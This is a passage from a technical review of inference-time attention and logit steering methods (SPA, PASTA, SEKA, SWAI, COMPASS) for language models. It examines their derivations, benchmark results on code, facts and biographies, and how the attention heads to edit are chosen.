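At ω = 1, SPA leaves the logits unchanged, and above 1 it adds ω − 1 times the difference that the marked text makes to them. Context-aware decoding has the same form, $z + \alpha(z - z^-)$, with α equal to ω − 1. An ω of 1.25 therefore corresponds to an α of 0.25, and the α of 1 that Shi and colleagues used for contradictory documents corresponds to an ω of 2. The two methods differ in how they produce the second set of logits and in what they use it for.

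The Garnett prompt shows how a small ω can reverse a choice. Suppose the user marks the sentence with the new fact, and that masking it changes the logits of "basketball" and "baseball" from 5 and 4 to 6 and −1. With ω = 1.25, the result is:

| Token | Original | Masked | Difference | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 5 | 6 | −1 | 5 + 0.25 × (−1) = 4.75 |
| baseball | 4 | −1 | 5 | 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.25 |

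If these are the only plausible tokens, the probability of "baseball" rises from 27% to 62%. The original gap was 1 in favour of "basketball", and the marked text had already moved the gap by 6 towards "baseball". A quarter of that is 1.5, which is enough to reverse the order. If the marked text had moved the gap by less than 4, "basketball" would have stayed ahead. SPA at this strength therefore mostly changes close decisions and those that the marked text already influences strongly.

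The chosen token becomes part of both inputs before the next step. Both runs therefore always have the same program so far, and the difference between them reflects only the marked text.

### What the derivation assumes

Tian and Zhang justify their estimate of the slope by assuming that the interval from 0 to 1 is "sufficiently small", but 0 and 1 are only labels for the masked and original runs. Their approximation depends on whether the logits change in a nearly straight line between those runs and a little beyond. For a smooth function, the error in each logit is $\omega(\omega-1)/2$ times the second derivative at some point between 0 and ω. The multiplier is about 0.16 at ω = 1.25 and 1 at ω = 2, so the approximation is easier to defend for mild steering.

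The size of the second derivative remains unknown. In an appendix, Tian and Zhang consider including it and give the standard estimate

$$F''(0) \approx F(1) - 2F(0) + F(-1)$$

This requires a third point, $F(-1)$, which they calculate from their own linear formula. That formula gives $F(-1) = 2F(0) - F(1)$, and substituting it makes the estimate exactly zero:

$$F(1) - 2F(0) + 2F(0) - F(1) = 0$$

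The result would be zero for any model and any prompt, because a point taken from a straight line cannot show curvature. Tian and Zhang observe that they can express the result only as a combination of the two runs, however many terms they keep. This follows from having only two measurements and is not evidence that the higher terms are small. Testing whether they are small would need a third run, for example with input vectors halfway between the placeholder and the original tokens.

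Anyone doing such a run would also have to define "half the influence". Tian and Zhang explain that scaling a text's influence differs from scaling its input vectors, which carry information about position as well as meaning. They don't offer another way to measure the influence, so there is no independent value of $F(1.25)$ to compare with their approximation.

Measurements by Lee and colleagues suggest that the step can be large. Replacing a passage with an unrelated one lowered the log probability of the tokens in the model's answer by about 5 on average in a typical model, which corresponds to dividing their probability by well over 100. The effects of different parts of the prompt also did not add up. Replacing the passage and the instruction together had about 77% of the sum of their separate effects. These were question-answering tasks, and Lee and colleagues replaced the text instead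 of masking it, so the figures do not measure SPA's error on code, but they do make it unsafe to assume that the error is negligible.

SPA can still work if the derivation fails. Its formula, like that of context-aware decoding, favours the tokens that the marked text makes more likely, and this interpretation needs no approximation. Experiments are needed to test whether favouring these tokens improves the answers.

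EMO, a method from Xia and colleagues, uses feedback from a judge model to rewrite the system prompt, then compares the logits under the old and new prompts and amplifies the difference. They prove that this brings the model closer to the desired output if the new prompt is an improvement, the correction points in the right direction on average, and the correction strength is small enough, but the proof does not cover the strength they use. In tests on eight models, the logit correction added an average of 1.53 points to the gain from rewriting the prompt alone.

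### SPA's results on code

Tian and Zhang tested SPA on six code models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They used HumanEval, MBPP, and versions of both with more test cases. They also used BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks require software libraries, and LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems from programming competitions. For each model and benchmark, they chose ω on a fifth of the tasks and measured Pass@1 on the rest, repeating this for all five fifths.

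SPA improved 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark and left the other unchanged. The largest gain was 12.9 points, for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, which put it ahead of the unsteered 33-billion-parameter version. The table shows Pass@1 in per cent, before and after steering.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono 350M | 15.3 → 20.1 | 19.6 → 27.4 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 1.1 → 1.5 |
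| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.4 → 70.1 | 58.2 → 60.9 | 2.5 → 3.4 | 6.5 → 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6 → 88.5 | 67.0 → 71.0 | 12.7 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 10.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 33.6 → 44.0 | 50.9 → 54.3 | 3.4 → 4.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 67.7 → 75.6 | 78.0 → 82.0 | 13.3 → 14.3 | 7.0 → 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 81.7 → 86.2 | 73.4 → 79.4 | 18.9 → 21.5 | 11.9 → 15.8 |

These figures are biased in SPA's favor because it was used only when the model's first program failed the benchmark's test cases. SPA could not make a correct program worse, and it gave failed tasks a second attempt that the unsteered model did not get. Tian and Zhang also report results with SPA switched on for every task, which is a fairer comparison. The average gain on HumanEval was then 4.7 points instead of 7.4, and the gain for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder was 7.6 instead of 12.9. If all else was equal,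 the 5.3-point difference for DeepSeek-Coder is the share of all tasks, about one in nineteen, that it solved without SPA but failed with it. No model's score fell on the five benchmarks they tested this way, though one score did not change.

When SPA was switched on for every task, it helped most with long prompts. Tian and Zhang divided HumanEval into thirds by prompt length and found average gains of about 1 point for the shortest prompts, 3 for the middle third and 12 for the longest. They take this as support for attention dilution. But the models also had more room to improve on long prompts, since without steering they solved 31% of those tasks and 74% of those with short prompts.

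Marking only the plain-language description gave the best result on HumanEval, an average gain of 5.5 points, compared with 4.8 for marking the whole prompt. Less intuitively, marking only the words that human programmers had identified as important gave a smaller gain of 3.7 points. Tian and Zhang suggest that different parts of the description matter at different steps, and that apparently meaningless tokens such as separators may also matter.

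SPA helped less outside programming. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the HumanEval score by 9.8 points, but raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA by only 3.1 points and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by only 1.1. It had no effect on MMLU and almost none on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Tian and Zhang attribute the smaller gains to short answers, which leave little time for attention to drift away from the prompt.

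When they asked for ten programs per task instead of one, SPA at first brought no improvement. They generated the programs with beam search, which keeps several partial texts and ranks them by total probability, and they suspect that SPA amplifies noise among the lower-ranked tokens. They solved the problem by using the adjusted logits to propose tokens and the original probabilities to rank the texts, and the share of tasks with at least one correct program rose by an average of 3.4 points.

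### Token scores from labelled text

SPA needs a marked passage, which makes it unsuitable for general qualities such as a simple or polite style. An and colleagues propose SWAI for such qualities. It needs neither a second model nor a second run, and it uses a table of scores that the software prepares in advance by counting tokens in labelled texts.

For reading level, they used news articles that exist in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. For each token $v$ and each level $r$, the software compares the odds of the token in texts at that level with its odds in all the others:

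$$S_r(v) = \frac{\log \text{odds}_r(v) - \log \text{odds}_{\text{rest}}(v)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_r(v)} + \dfrac{1}{n_{\text{rest}}(v)}}}$$

where $n_r(v)$ and $n_{\text{rest}}(v)$ are the token's counts, slightly increased to avoid zeros. The denominator is large for rare tokens, which keeps a word that happened to appear twice in one group from getting a high score. "People", "very" and "money" score highly for elementary texts, and "potential" and "largely" for advanced ones. In a similar table for politeness, "Thanks" is the top token for polite requests and "why" for impolite ones.

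During generation, the software takes the model's 100 likeliest tokens, finds the 50 with the highest scores for the desired style, and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. If the favoured half held 40% of the probability among the 100 candidates, its share rises to 75%. The relative probabilities within each half stay the same, and tokens outside the top 100 get no boost, so the method does not force in words that make no sense in context.

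An and colleagues tested SWAI on two Llama models, which rewrote articles to a target reading level and short requests to a target level of politeness. GPT-4o then assigned each text to one of three classes, so guessing would be right about a third of the time if the classes were equally common. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o placed in the intended class.

| Method | Reading level, 8B | Reading level, 1B | Politeness, 8B | Politeness, 1B |
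|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 49.5 |
| GeDi | 39.0 | 37.7 | 22.1 | 15.6 |
| DExperts | 35.1 | 15.6 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| SWAI | 84.5 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 79.2 |

SWAI's lead over the other methods is less impressive than it looks. An and colleagues used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so prompting was bound to do badly. DExperts' reading-level results agreed with the intended levels no better than chance by a standard measure, which suggests it was not working properly on this task. On politeness, where DExperts did work, SWAI led by about 8 points, but its text was less fluent as measured by perplexity. In a third test, on generating toxic or non-toxic text, SWAI was slightly more accurate than DExperts (78.3% against 76.9%), but DExperts had the better F1 score, which also accounts for how many texts of each kind a method misses.

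The evidence that the scores themselves steer the model is stronger. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points on reading level and by 25 to 36 on politeness. When they used the advanced table to ask for elementary texts, accuracy for that level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The software allowed longer texts for higher reading levels, which could have revealed the level, but the same limits applied with the shuffled scores, so they don't explain the drop in accuracy from shuffling.

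Three human readers also recognised the intended reading levels, though less often than GPT-4o. They chose the correct level about 78% of the time for elementary texts, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced.

An and colleagues argue that editing a model's internal activations requires choices specific to each architecture and can harm fluency or reasoning. They did not test SWAI against any such edit, whether to attention heads or to the hidden state.

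## What happens when both are tried on the same tasks

Two papers compare PASTA and SPA directly and reach opposite results, with each method doing better on the kind of task its developers had chosen. Tian and Zhang, who developed SPA, tested both methods on code and found that SPA's average gain was about four times PASTA's. Li and colleagues, in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, used three tasks from the original PASTA experiments and found that PASTA beat SPA in 9 of 15 combinations of task and model.

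### Code generation

Tian and Zhang ran the comparison on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA2-7B and GPT-J because PASTA's published software supports only these models, and they found the software hard to adapt to others. The table shows the gains in Pass@1, in percentage points. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more test cases. The last two columns show SPA's average gains across the six code models from the main experiments, first with SPA used only on tasks the model had failed and then with SPA used on every task.

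| Benchmark | PASTA | SPA | SPA on code models, failed tasks only | SPA on code models, every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.22 | 7.32 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 1.22 | 4.88 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| MBPP | 1.17 | 4.22 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| MBPP+ | 0.94 | 3.51 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Tian and Zhang tested three models but give one figure for each method on each benchmark, and they do not explain how they combined the models. The figures may describe only one model, because all six for HumanEval, HumanEval+ and MBPP correspond to whole numbers of tasks on a single model, and averages over three models would rarely do that. On HumanEval, for example, the gains of 1.22 and 7.32 points equal 2 and 12 of the 164 tasks. If PASTA's gain is two tasks on one model, it could easily be chance.

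The comparison did not test either of the proposed explanations for PASTA's weak showing. Varying the strength of PASTA's edit on code could have shown whether internal edits are too sensitive. Comparing the heads selected on code with those selected on other tasks could have shown whether the useful heads differ from task to task. The comparison also leaves out which tasks were used to select PASTA's heads and which part of the prompt was marked for PASTA.

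The models are probably not the cause, since Zhang and colleagues had obtained PASTA's large gains on facts, biographies and pronouns with the same models, LLaMA-7B and GPT-J. Something about code, or about how Tian and Zhang set PASTA up for it, made the difference.

### The second attempt

In the main experiments, SPA could not break a correct program because it ran only on tasks the model had already failed. Tian and Zhang do not say whether they also limited PASTA to failed tasks.

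If they did, the comparison is fair as it stands. If they ran PASTA on every task, SPA had an advantage, and results from the code models help estimate its size. On those models, SPA kept 60% to 71% of its gain when it ran on every task. If the same held for the models in the comparison, SPA's gain on HumanEval would shrink from 7.3 points to about 4.6, still well above PASTA's 1.2.

The reverse correction is impossible to estimate without a count of the programs that PASTA repaired and spoiled. A net gain of two tasks could mean that PASTA solved two more tasks and spoiled none, or that it solved ten and spoiled eight. In the second case, filtering would have raised PASTA's gain to ten tasks, close to SPA's twelve.

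Methods that also use test results are a fairer comparison for filtered SPA. One such method, Self-Debugging, shows the model its error messages and asks it to repair the program. In Tian and Zhang's comparison, Self-Debugging gained 4.2 points and SPA gained 7.7. This suggests that SPA's gain does not come only from a second attempt, although a second attempt without steering would have been a more direct control.

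The filter also limits where the result applies. The larger gains are relevant to a programmer who has test cases and can use SPA as a fallback after a failure. A user without tests can expect results closer to the figures in the last column.

### Facts, biographies and pronouns

Li and colleagues had developed SEKA, a method that edits key vectors before the model computes its attention weights. They included PASTA and SPA as competitors to SEKA, so they had no obvious reason to favour one over the other. They tested three Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models in their base versions, which are not trained to follow instructions. Another baseline put two asterisks on either side of the important text to mark it as bold.

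All scores in the table are percentages. The CounterFact scores are for the original questions, and the pronoun-changing scores use the corrected measure, which penalises missing text.

| Task | Model | Unsteered | Bold markers | PASTA | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 65.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 69.3 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 84.2 |
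| | Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 93.9 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 93.8 |
| | Average | 44.4 | 53.1 | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| Bias in Bios | Qwen3-4B | 79.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 68.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 37.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 48.0 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 46.9 |
| | Average | 84.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 51.6 |
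| Pronoun changing | Qwen3-4B | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 80.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 72.6 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| | Gemma3-4B | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 76.1 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 86.4 |
| | Average | 85.0 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 81.4 |

The clearest result is on Bias in Bios, where SPA lowered every model's score by 12 to 44 points and more than halved Qwen3-8B's. PASTA raised the scores of four models by 3 to 10 points and lowered Gemma3-4B's by 7. These differences are too large to be due to chance, since Li and colleagues used about 5,000 test examples for this task.

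On CounterFact, both methods improved every model's score, and their average scores were almost equal. PASTA led by 32 and 23 points on the two smaller Qwen3 models, while SPA led by 7 to 25 points on the other three models. Rewording the questions didn't change which method scored higher on each model. On the original questions, PASTA's score fell as the models got larger in both families. SPA's score rose with size in Qwen3 and stayed level in Gemma 3.

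Every model except Gemma3-4B already did well at pronoun changing, which left little room for improvement. PASTA raised Gemma3-4B's score by 26 points and SPA raised it by 35. Both methods could considerably lower the scores of the other four models. PASTA lowered Gemma3-12B's score by 25 points and Qwen3-14B's by 7, and SPA lowered all four.

Li and colleagues tried three ways of choosing PASTA's heads and reported the best result for each task and model. This favoured PASTA, because a user without labelled examples couldn't tell which way was best. With only the heads from PASTA's original search, the winner between PASTA and SPA would change in one of the 15 combinations of task and model, pronoun changing on Qwen3-4B, where PASTA would score 47.2%.

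SEKA, which also steers attention, scored at least 98% on CounterFact with all five models and beat SPA in all 15 combinations, so PASTA's poor results do not show that steering attention fails on these models.

*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar table for the same five models. Its figures for PASTA and SPA match those of Li and colleagues to two decimal places, including SPA's 37.02% for Qwen3-8B on Bias in Bios, so they probably come from the same runs and don't independently confirm the earlier results.

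### Two asterisks

The bold markers need no access to the model's internals or logits, yet they improved 14 of the 15 scores, compared with 12 for PASTA and 6 for SPA. On Bias in Bios, the markers came within a point of PASTA's average and scored higher than PASTA on Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-4B. On pronoun changing, the markers' average was slightly higher than either steering method's.

Markers added only 3 to 17 points on CounterFact, while PASTA added 23 to 54. On the reworded questions, markers slightly lowered the scores of both Gemma 3 models. A marker apparently helps a model pick out a sentence, but it often isn't enough to make the model answer according to a claim that contradicts what it learned in training.

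The effect of markers depends on the model. Asterisks sharply lowered LLaMA-7B's average in the original PASTA experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 has become partly responsive to this kind of emphasis, and they found Gemma3-4B less responsive. It makes sense to try markers on a current model before using either method.

Instruction training also changes how much steering can improve a model's scores. Ge and colleagues ran three instruction-trained models on the same tasks, but only without steering. Gemma3-4B scored 78.5% on pronoun changing, compared with 41.3% for the base version. A model trained for chat may therefore not need much of what PASTA and SPA added on that task. CounterFact remained difficult, with scores of 55% to 68%.

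### The length of the answer

Tian and Zhang attribute SPA's lack of gain on MMLU to the benchmark's short answers, which leave little time for attention dilution. The same could be true of Bias in Bios, where the answer is only a word or two.

The CounterFact results contradict this explanation. The score compares the probabilities of the first tokens of the new and old facts, so there is no generated text for attention to drift towards. SPA still gained between 20 and 48 points.

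Longer answers don't fit the pattern well either. Pronoun changing means rewriting a whole biography, and SPA made four of the five models worse at it. The mathematics problems in GSM8K take several steps to solve, but SPA helped far less there than on HumanEval. Too little dilution could explain why SPA fails to help with short answers, but not why it would lower a model's score by 44 points.

### The length of the prompt

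Within HumanEval, SPA's gains rise with prompt length. With SPA on for every task, all six models improved on the longest third of the prompts, by 4 to 26 points. Two models got slightly worse on short prompts, but each third has only about 55 tasks, so one task is worth 1.8 points.

The largest of these gains is doubtful. For the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, the unsteered scores on the three groups average 52.3%, but the main results give the same model 66.4% on HumanEval. The two figures should roughly agree, because the groups are equal in size. The steered scores average 65.2%, still below the unsteered score in the main results. Without this model, the average gain on long prompts falls from 11.7 to 8.8 points, which is still larger than the gain of about 1 or 2 points on the other two groups.

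Prompt length does not explain the results on the other tasks. SPA's largest gains were on CounterFact, where prompts are usually a few short sentences, and its largest losses were on Bias in Bios, where the prompt contains an entire biography.

Some evidence suggests that PASTA works poorly on very long prompts. Li and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models questions with 30 passages each, only one of which contained the answer. Models often miss an answer in the middle of such a prompt. PASTA generally made accuracy lower than that of the unsteered model, whether the middle passages or all 30 were marked. They did not test SPA on this task, so the results don't show which method works better on long prompts.

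### What the marked text adds

The starting scores in the table predict SPA's results better than either kind of length. SPA raised all six scores that began below 56% and lowered all nine that began above 76%. Five of the six gains are on CounterFact, so the task could explain them instead of the starting score. But the sixth is Gemma3-4B on pronoun changing, and it was the only model that scored badly on that task without steering.

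SPA's formula may explain this. It favours tokens that the marked text makes *more* likely, and these differ from the most likely tokens when the rest of the prompt already points to the right answer. In CounterFact, little except the marked sentence supports the new fact, whereas in Bias in Bios, later sentences often imply the occupation that the first sentence names.

Suppose a biography first calls someone a photographer in New York, then describes her fashion photography. The invented logits below show how SPA could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

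| Token | Original | Masked | Difference | SPA, ω = 1.25 | SPA, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographer | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6.125 | 6.5 |
| model | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 7 |

The first sentence adds little to "photographer", which was already likely, but more to "model", which started lower. A mild adjustment keeps "photographer", the right answer, ahead, while a strong one puts "model" first. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in context-aware decoding.

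This explains the direction of SPA's results on CounterFact and Bias in Bios, but the size of the losses is still surprising. Context-aware decoding lowered the scores of Lee and colleagues' models by an average of 2.1 points on ordinary passages, a much smaller drop than SPA caused in any model on Bias in Bios. A model with a high starting score can also still improve. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder solved 82% of HumanEval without steering and gained 3 points with SPA on for every task.

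### Strength and mask

The strength setting, ω, could explain the size of the losses. SPA changes almost nothing when ω is close to 1. If Li and colleagues had tuned ω separately for each task and allowed such values, they should have chosen one whenever stronger settings did harm. SPA might then have brought no benefit on Bias in Bios, but it should not have lost 12 to 44 points. The losses therefore suggest that they did not tune SPA this way, or that their setup differed in more than ω.

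Using one strong SPA setting for all three tasks would produce much the same pattern as Li and colleagues' table. It would help on CounterFact, where the marked sentence holds the answer and little else supports it, and lower scores where the model already answered well. Li and colleagues publish the settings they chose for SEKA on each task and model, but not SPA's ω, so this explanation remains an inference. It fits Tian and Zhang's own tests outside programming, where SPA's gains were small but no score fell.

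The choice of mask token is another possible cause. Tian and Zhang used the unknown-word token for CodeLlama and the padding token for DeepSeek-Coder. Some models use their end-of-text marker for padding, and a row of these could signal that the document has ended. The difference between the two runs would then reflect that signal as well as the missing text.

Li and colleagues do not report which token they used, and neither paper compares different tokens. An unsuitable token would presumably have hurt results on CounterFact too, where SPA worked well on the same models. It could still have hurt results more on Bias in Bios, where the mask covers the opening of the prompt, but it is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

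### Material outside the marked text

PASTA may have done poorly on code for a different reason. It leaves the edited heads with little attention for unmarked text. This is harmless if the marked text contains the whole answer, as it does in CounterFact and usually in Bias in Bios. But a program depends on the description of the task and also on the function's name, its arguments and any examples in the prompt. If Tian and Zhang marked only the description, PASTA would have drawn attention away from the rest.

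The pronoun task is similar, because the user marks the instruction but the model has to copy the biography. PASTA's losses on Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B fit the explanation that the model gives too little attention to unmarked text, as does GPT-J's tendency in the original experiments to produce valid JSON with the wrong occupation. SPA avoids this problem because its first run uses the full prompt with normal attention. But PASTA also lowered Gemma3-4B's score on Bias in Bios, where the marked sentence names the occupation, so too little attention to unmarked text cannot explain all of its failures.

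## Does the result depend on which heads are edited?

When Li and colleagues tested PASTA on pronoun changing with Qwen3-4B, it scored 96% with one set of heads and 47% with another. Tian and Zhang's objection that someone has to find the right heads is therefore serious for PASTA. The objection is weaker for methods that find heads with little effort, and it doesn't apply to methods that edit every head, provided those methods work.

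### How PASTA chooses its heads

PASTA's search, called profiling, tries out the edit on each head separately. Zhang and colleagues start with several tasks, each with 1,000 labelled examples, and proceed as follows:

1. Apply the edit to a single head, run the model on one task's examples and record the score.
2. Repeat this for every head in every layer, and rank the heads by score.
3. Do the same for the other tasks, which gives one ranking per task.
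4. Keep the heads that are in the top k of every ranking.

Suppose k is 3, and the best heads are A, B and C for one task and C, E and A for another. PASTA then edits A and C. It drops B, even though B came second on the first task.

In practice k is large. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and setting k to 300, 400 and 500 left 25, 53 and 86 of them. GPT-J has 448 heads, and values of k from 250 to 350 left between 52 and 153. A head entered GPT-J's largest set if it ranked above the bottom 98 on every task, so the procedure removes harmful heads more than it picks out the best ones.

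Some overlap between the rankings is expected by chance. If four rankings of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads were unrelated, each head would have a $(400/1024)^4$, or 2.3%, chance of being in the top 400 of all four, so about 24 heads would be in all four by chance. The actual number was 53, so the tasks share useful heads. For GPT-J, the same calculation gives between 43 and 167 heads for the values of k that Zhang and colleagues used, close to the 52 to 153 they found. If these counts refer to all four tasks, GPT-J's rankings agreed hardly more than unrelated rankings would.

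### Editing other heads instead

Zhang and colleagues compared editing selected heads in LLaMA-7B with editing all heads, whole layers or single heads. On JSON formatting, editing all heads gave a worse result than no steering. They suggest that editing every head amplifies the marked instruction so much that the model loses other information it needs. On this task and the other three, results also varied widely between layers and between heads in the same layer, so finding a good layer is not enough.

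The table compares three ways of using the rankings to choose heads. One edits only the top heads for the task at hand, another edits the union of the top heads for all tasks, and the third, PASTA's usual choice, edits their intersection. All figures are percentages, and the averages cover all four tasks unless the heading excludes one.

| Heads edited | LLaMA-7B average | GPT-J average | GPT-J average without JSON | GPT-J, valid JSON | GPT-J, right occupation in JSON |
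|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the task | 96.6 | 93.3 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 79.4 |
| Union | 92.2 | 88.2 | 94.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Intersection | 95.5 | 85.2 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 18.6 |

On LLaMA-7B, using one shared set of heads for every task lowered performance by about a point. On GPT-J it lowered performance by eight points, mostly because of JSON formatting, where editing the shared heads produced more valid JSON but rarely put the right occupation in it. Each of these heads had done reasonably well on this task when edited alone. Profiling never tests combinations, so it can't detect when heads that help individually hurt performance together.

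The number of heads edited may matter as much as which heads they are. For JSON formatting, Zhang and colleagues edited 153 of GPT-J's heads, a third of the total, and editing more heads makes the intervention stronger. They don't give the size of the task-specific set, so it may have done better because it was smaller. The prompt also mattered. PASTA gave the right occupation 68.1% of the time when they moved the instruction in front of the biography. A shared set therefore doesn't guarantee good results even on the tasks used to build it, and a user would have to check it on each new task and prompt.

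### Heads that reveal a behaviour without causing it

PASTA ranks heads by what happens when it edits them. *Inference-Time Intervention* and several later methods rank heads by how well a probe can predict the behaviour from their outputs, which doesn't show that editing those heads will change the behaviour. For example, a head might record the length of a question. Long questions tend to be harder, so the head's output helps predict whether the model will answer correctly, but changing that output doesn't make the question easier. A head can also carry the right information in a form that later layers don't use.

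Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, tested this on mathematics problems with prompts that asked for an answer without working. For each head, they computed the direction from its average output on problems the model got wrong to its average output on those it got right. Their method, also called COMPASS, edits eight heads. It adds a multiple of this direction to each head's output, as *Inference-Time Intervention* does, but chooses the heads by their predicted effect on the first output token.

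For every token, let $\Delta p$ be the share of correct answers that begin with it minus the share of incorrect answers that do. With $\theta$ for a head's direction and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, the head's score is

$$\text{score} = (\sigma\,\theta\, W_O W_U)\cdot \Delta p$$

One unit of steering adds the vector $\sigma\theta W_O$ to the hidden state, and $W_U$ converts this vector into changes in the logits. Suppose "To" begins 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, while a dollar sign begins 10% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones. Then $\Delta p$ is 0.4 for "To" and −0.4 for the dollar sign. If steering a head raises the logit of "To" by 2 and does not change the dollar sign's, the head scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it raises both logits by 3, the two contributions cancel and the head scores zero, no matter how easily a probe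 can predict correctness from that head.

The score doesn't account for how later layers change the edit, so Dutta and colleagues use it only near the end of the model. In the settings they show, the chosen heads are in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the last two layers of Qwen3-4B.

The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH-500. SVAMP has simple arithmetic word problems, and MATH-500 has harder problems, from algebra to precalculus.

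| Model | Heads edited | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 66.8 | 81.0 | 42.4 |
| | Chosen by probe | 73.8 | 68.7 | 23.6 |
| | Chosen by COMPASS | 83.7 | 85.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 76.2 | 81.0 | 55.2 |
| | Chosen by probe | 71.9 | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| | Chosen by COMPASS | 89.8 | 90.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | None | 49.4 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| | Chosen by probe | 22.3 | 64.0 | 30.3 |
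| | Chosen by COMPASS | 88.0 | 79.3 | 79.8 |

COMPASS improved all nine scores, while editing the heads with the most accurate probes lowered eight. The comparison is not entirely clean, because the heads chosen by probe accuracy could come from any layer, and the weakest edit that Dutta and colleagues tried on them was eight standard deviations. A much weaker edit would have left the scores nearly unchanged. The losses therefore show that strong edits to these heads lower scores, but they don't rule out that editing them could help.

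A better-controlled test kept the layers and strength fixed and changed only the heads. On MATH-500, Llama scored 45.0% with the selected heads, 41.1% with random heads from the same layers, and 40.8% without steering. This supports the selection, but the gain over no steering is only 21 problems out of 500, and the unsteered score in the main results is 1.6 points higher than the one in this test. The effect was much larger on GSM8K, where editing the single best head raised Llama's score from 65.0% to 75.1% and reversing the direction in the selected heads lowered it to 46.8%. With the same heads and strength, Llama also improved from 60.4% to 71.1% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems.

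These heads probably control whether the model shows its working. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and the steered models wrote short derivations where they had previously just stated an answer. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning gave 83.4% on GSM8K for Llama, about the same as COMPASS, and did better than COMPASS on the other two models. Since the edit comes so late in the model, directly raising the logit of "To" at the first step might achieve much of the same effect, but Dutta and colleagues did not try this.

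*ChainSearch* found no consistent advantage from editing selected heads. This also fits the warning about readable heads, because the study selected heads by how far apart their outputs were for correct and incorrect reasoning. But reversing the steering direction made no consistent difference either, so the directions may not have controlled the reasoning at all. In that case, no choice of heads would have helped. Editing readable heads does sometimes work, and in *Inference-Time Intervention* it gave better results than editing every head.

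### Choosing heads by their keys

SEKA, the method from Li and colleagues that edits the keys of marked tokens, replaces PASTA's long search with a simple measurement. For a key $k$, the new key is

$$k' = k + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^{+}P^{+}k + g^{-}P^{-}k\right)$$

$P^+$ and $P^-$ are projections, which keep only the part of a vector that lies along certain directions, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ set their strengths. Li and colleagues find the directions for each head using short synthetic texts, presenting each text alone, after a relevant question, and after an irrelevant question. $P^+$ keeps the main directions shared by the text's keys when it appears alone and when it follows the relevant question. $P^-$ keeps the weakest directions from the same calculation with the irrelevant question. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and model, the best setting for $g^-$ was zero, which removes the second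 term.

Suppose a key is (3, 4), $P^+$ keeps only the first number, $g^+$ is 2 and $g^-$ is 0. The new key is (6, 4). A query of (1, 0.5) gives a score of 5 with the old key and 8 with the new one. But a query of (−1, 2) gives 5 with the old key and only 2 with the new one, so the edit can reduce attention to the marked token, which PASTA's edit never does. This possible reduction may be why the tuned $g^+$ for Gemma3-12B on pronoun changing is negative.

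SEKA chooses heads by measuring how far each head's keys for the same words move when a relevant question replaces an irrelevant one. It edits only heads where the average distance exceeds a threshold. This test measures how a head's keys respond to relevance but doesn't measure the effect of editing the head, so the objection to readable heads applies here too.

Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the method by replacing the learned directions with random ones, and then by also removing the head filter. The table gives averages over their five models, in per cent.

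| Method | CounterFact | Bias in Bios | Pronoun changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.4 | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| SEKA | 98.8 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
| Random directions, filtered heads | 87.1 | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| Random directions, all heads | 86.4 | 80.6 | 63.7 |

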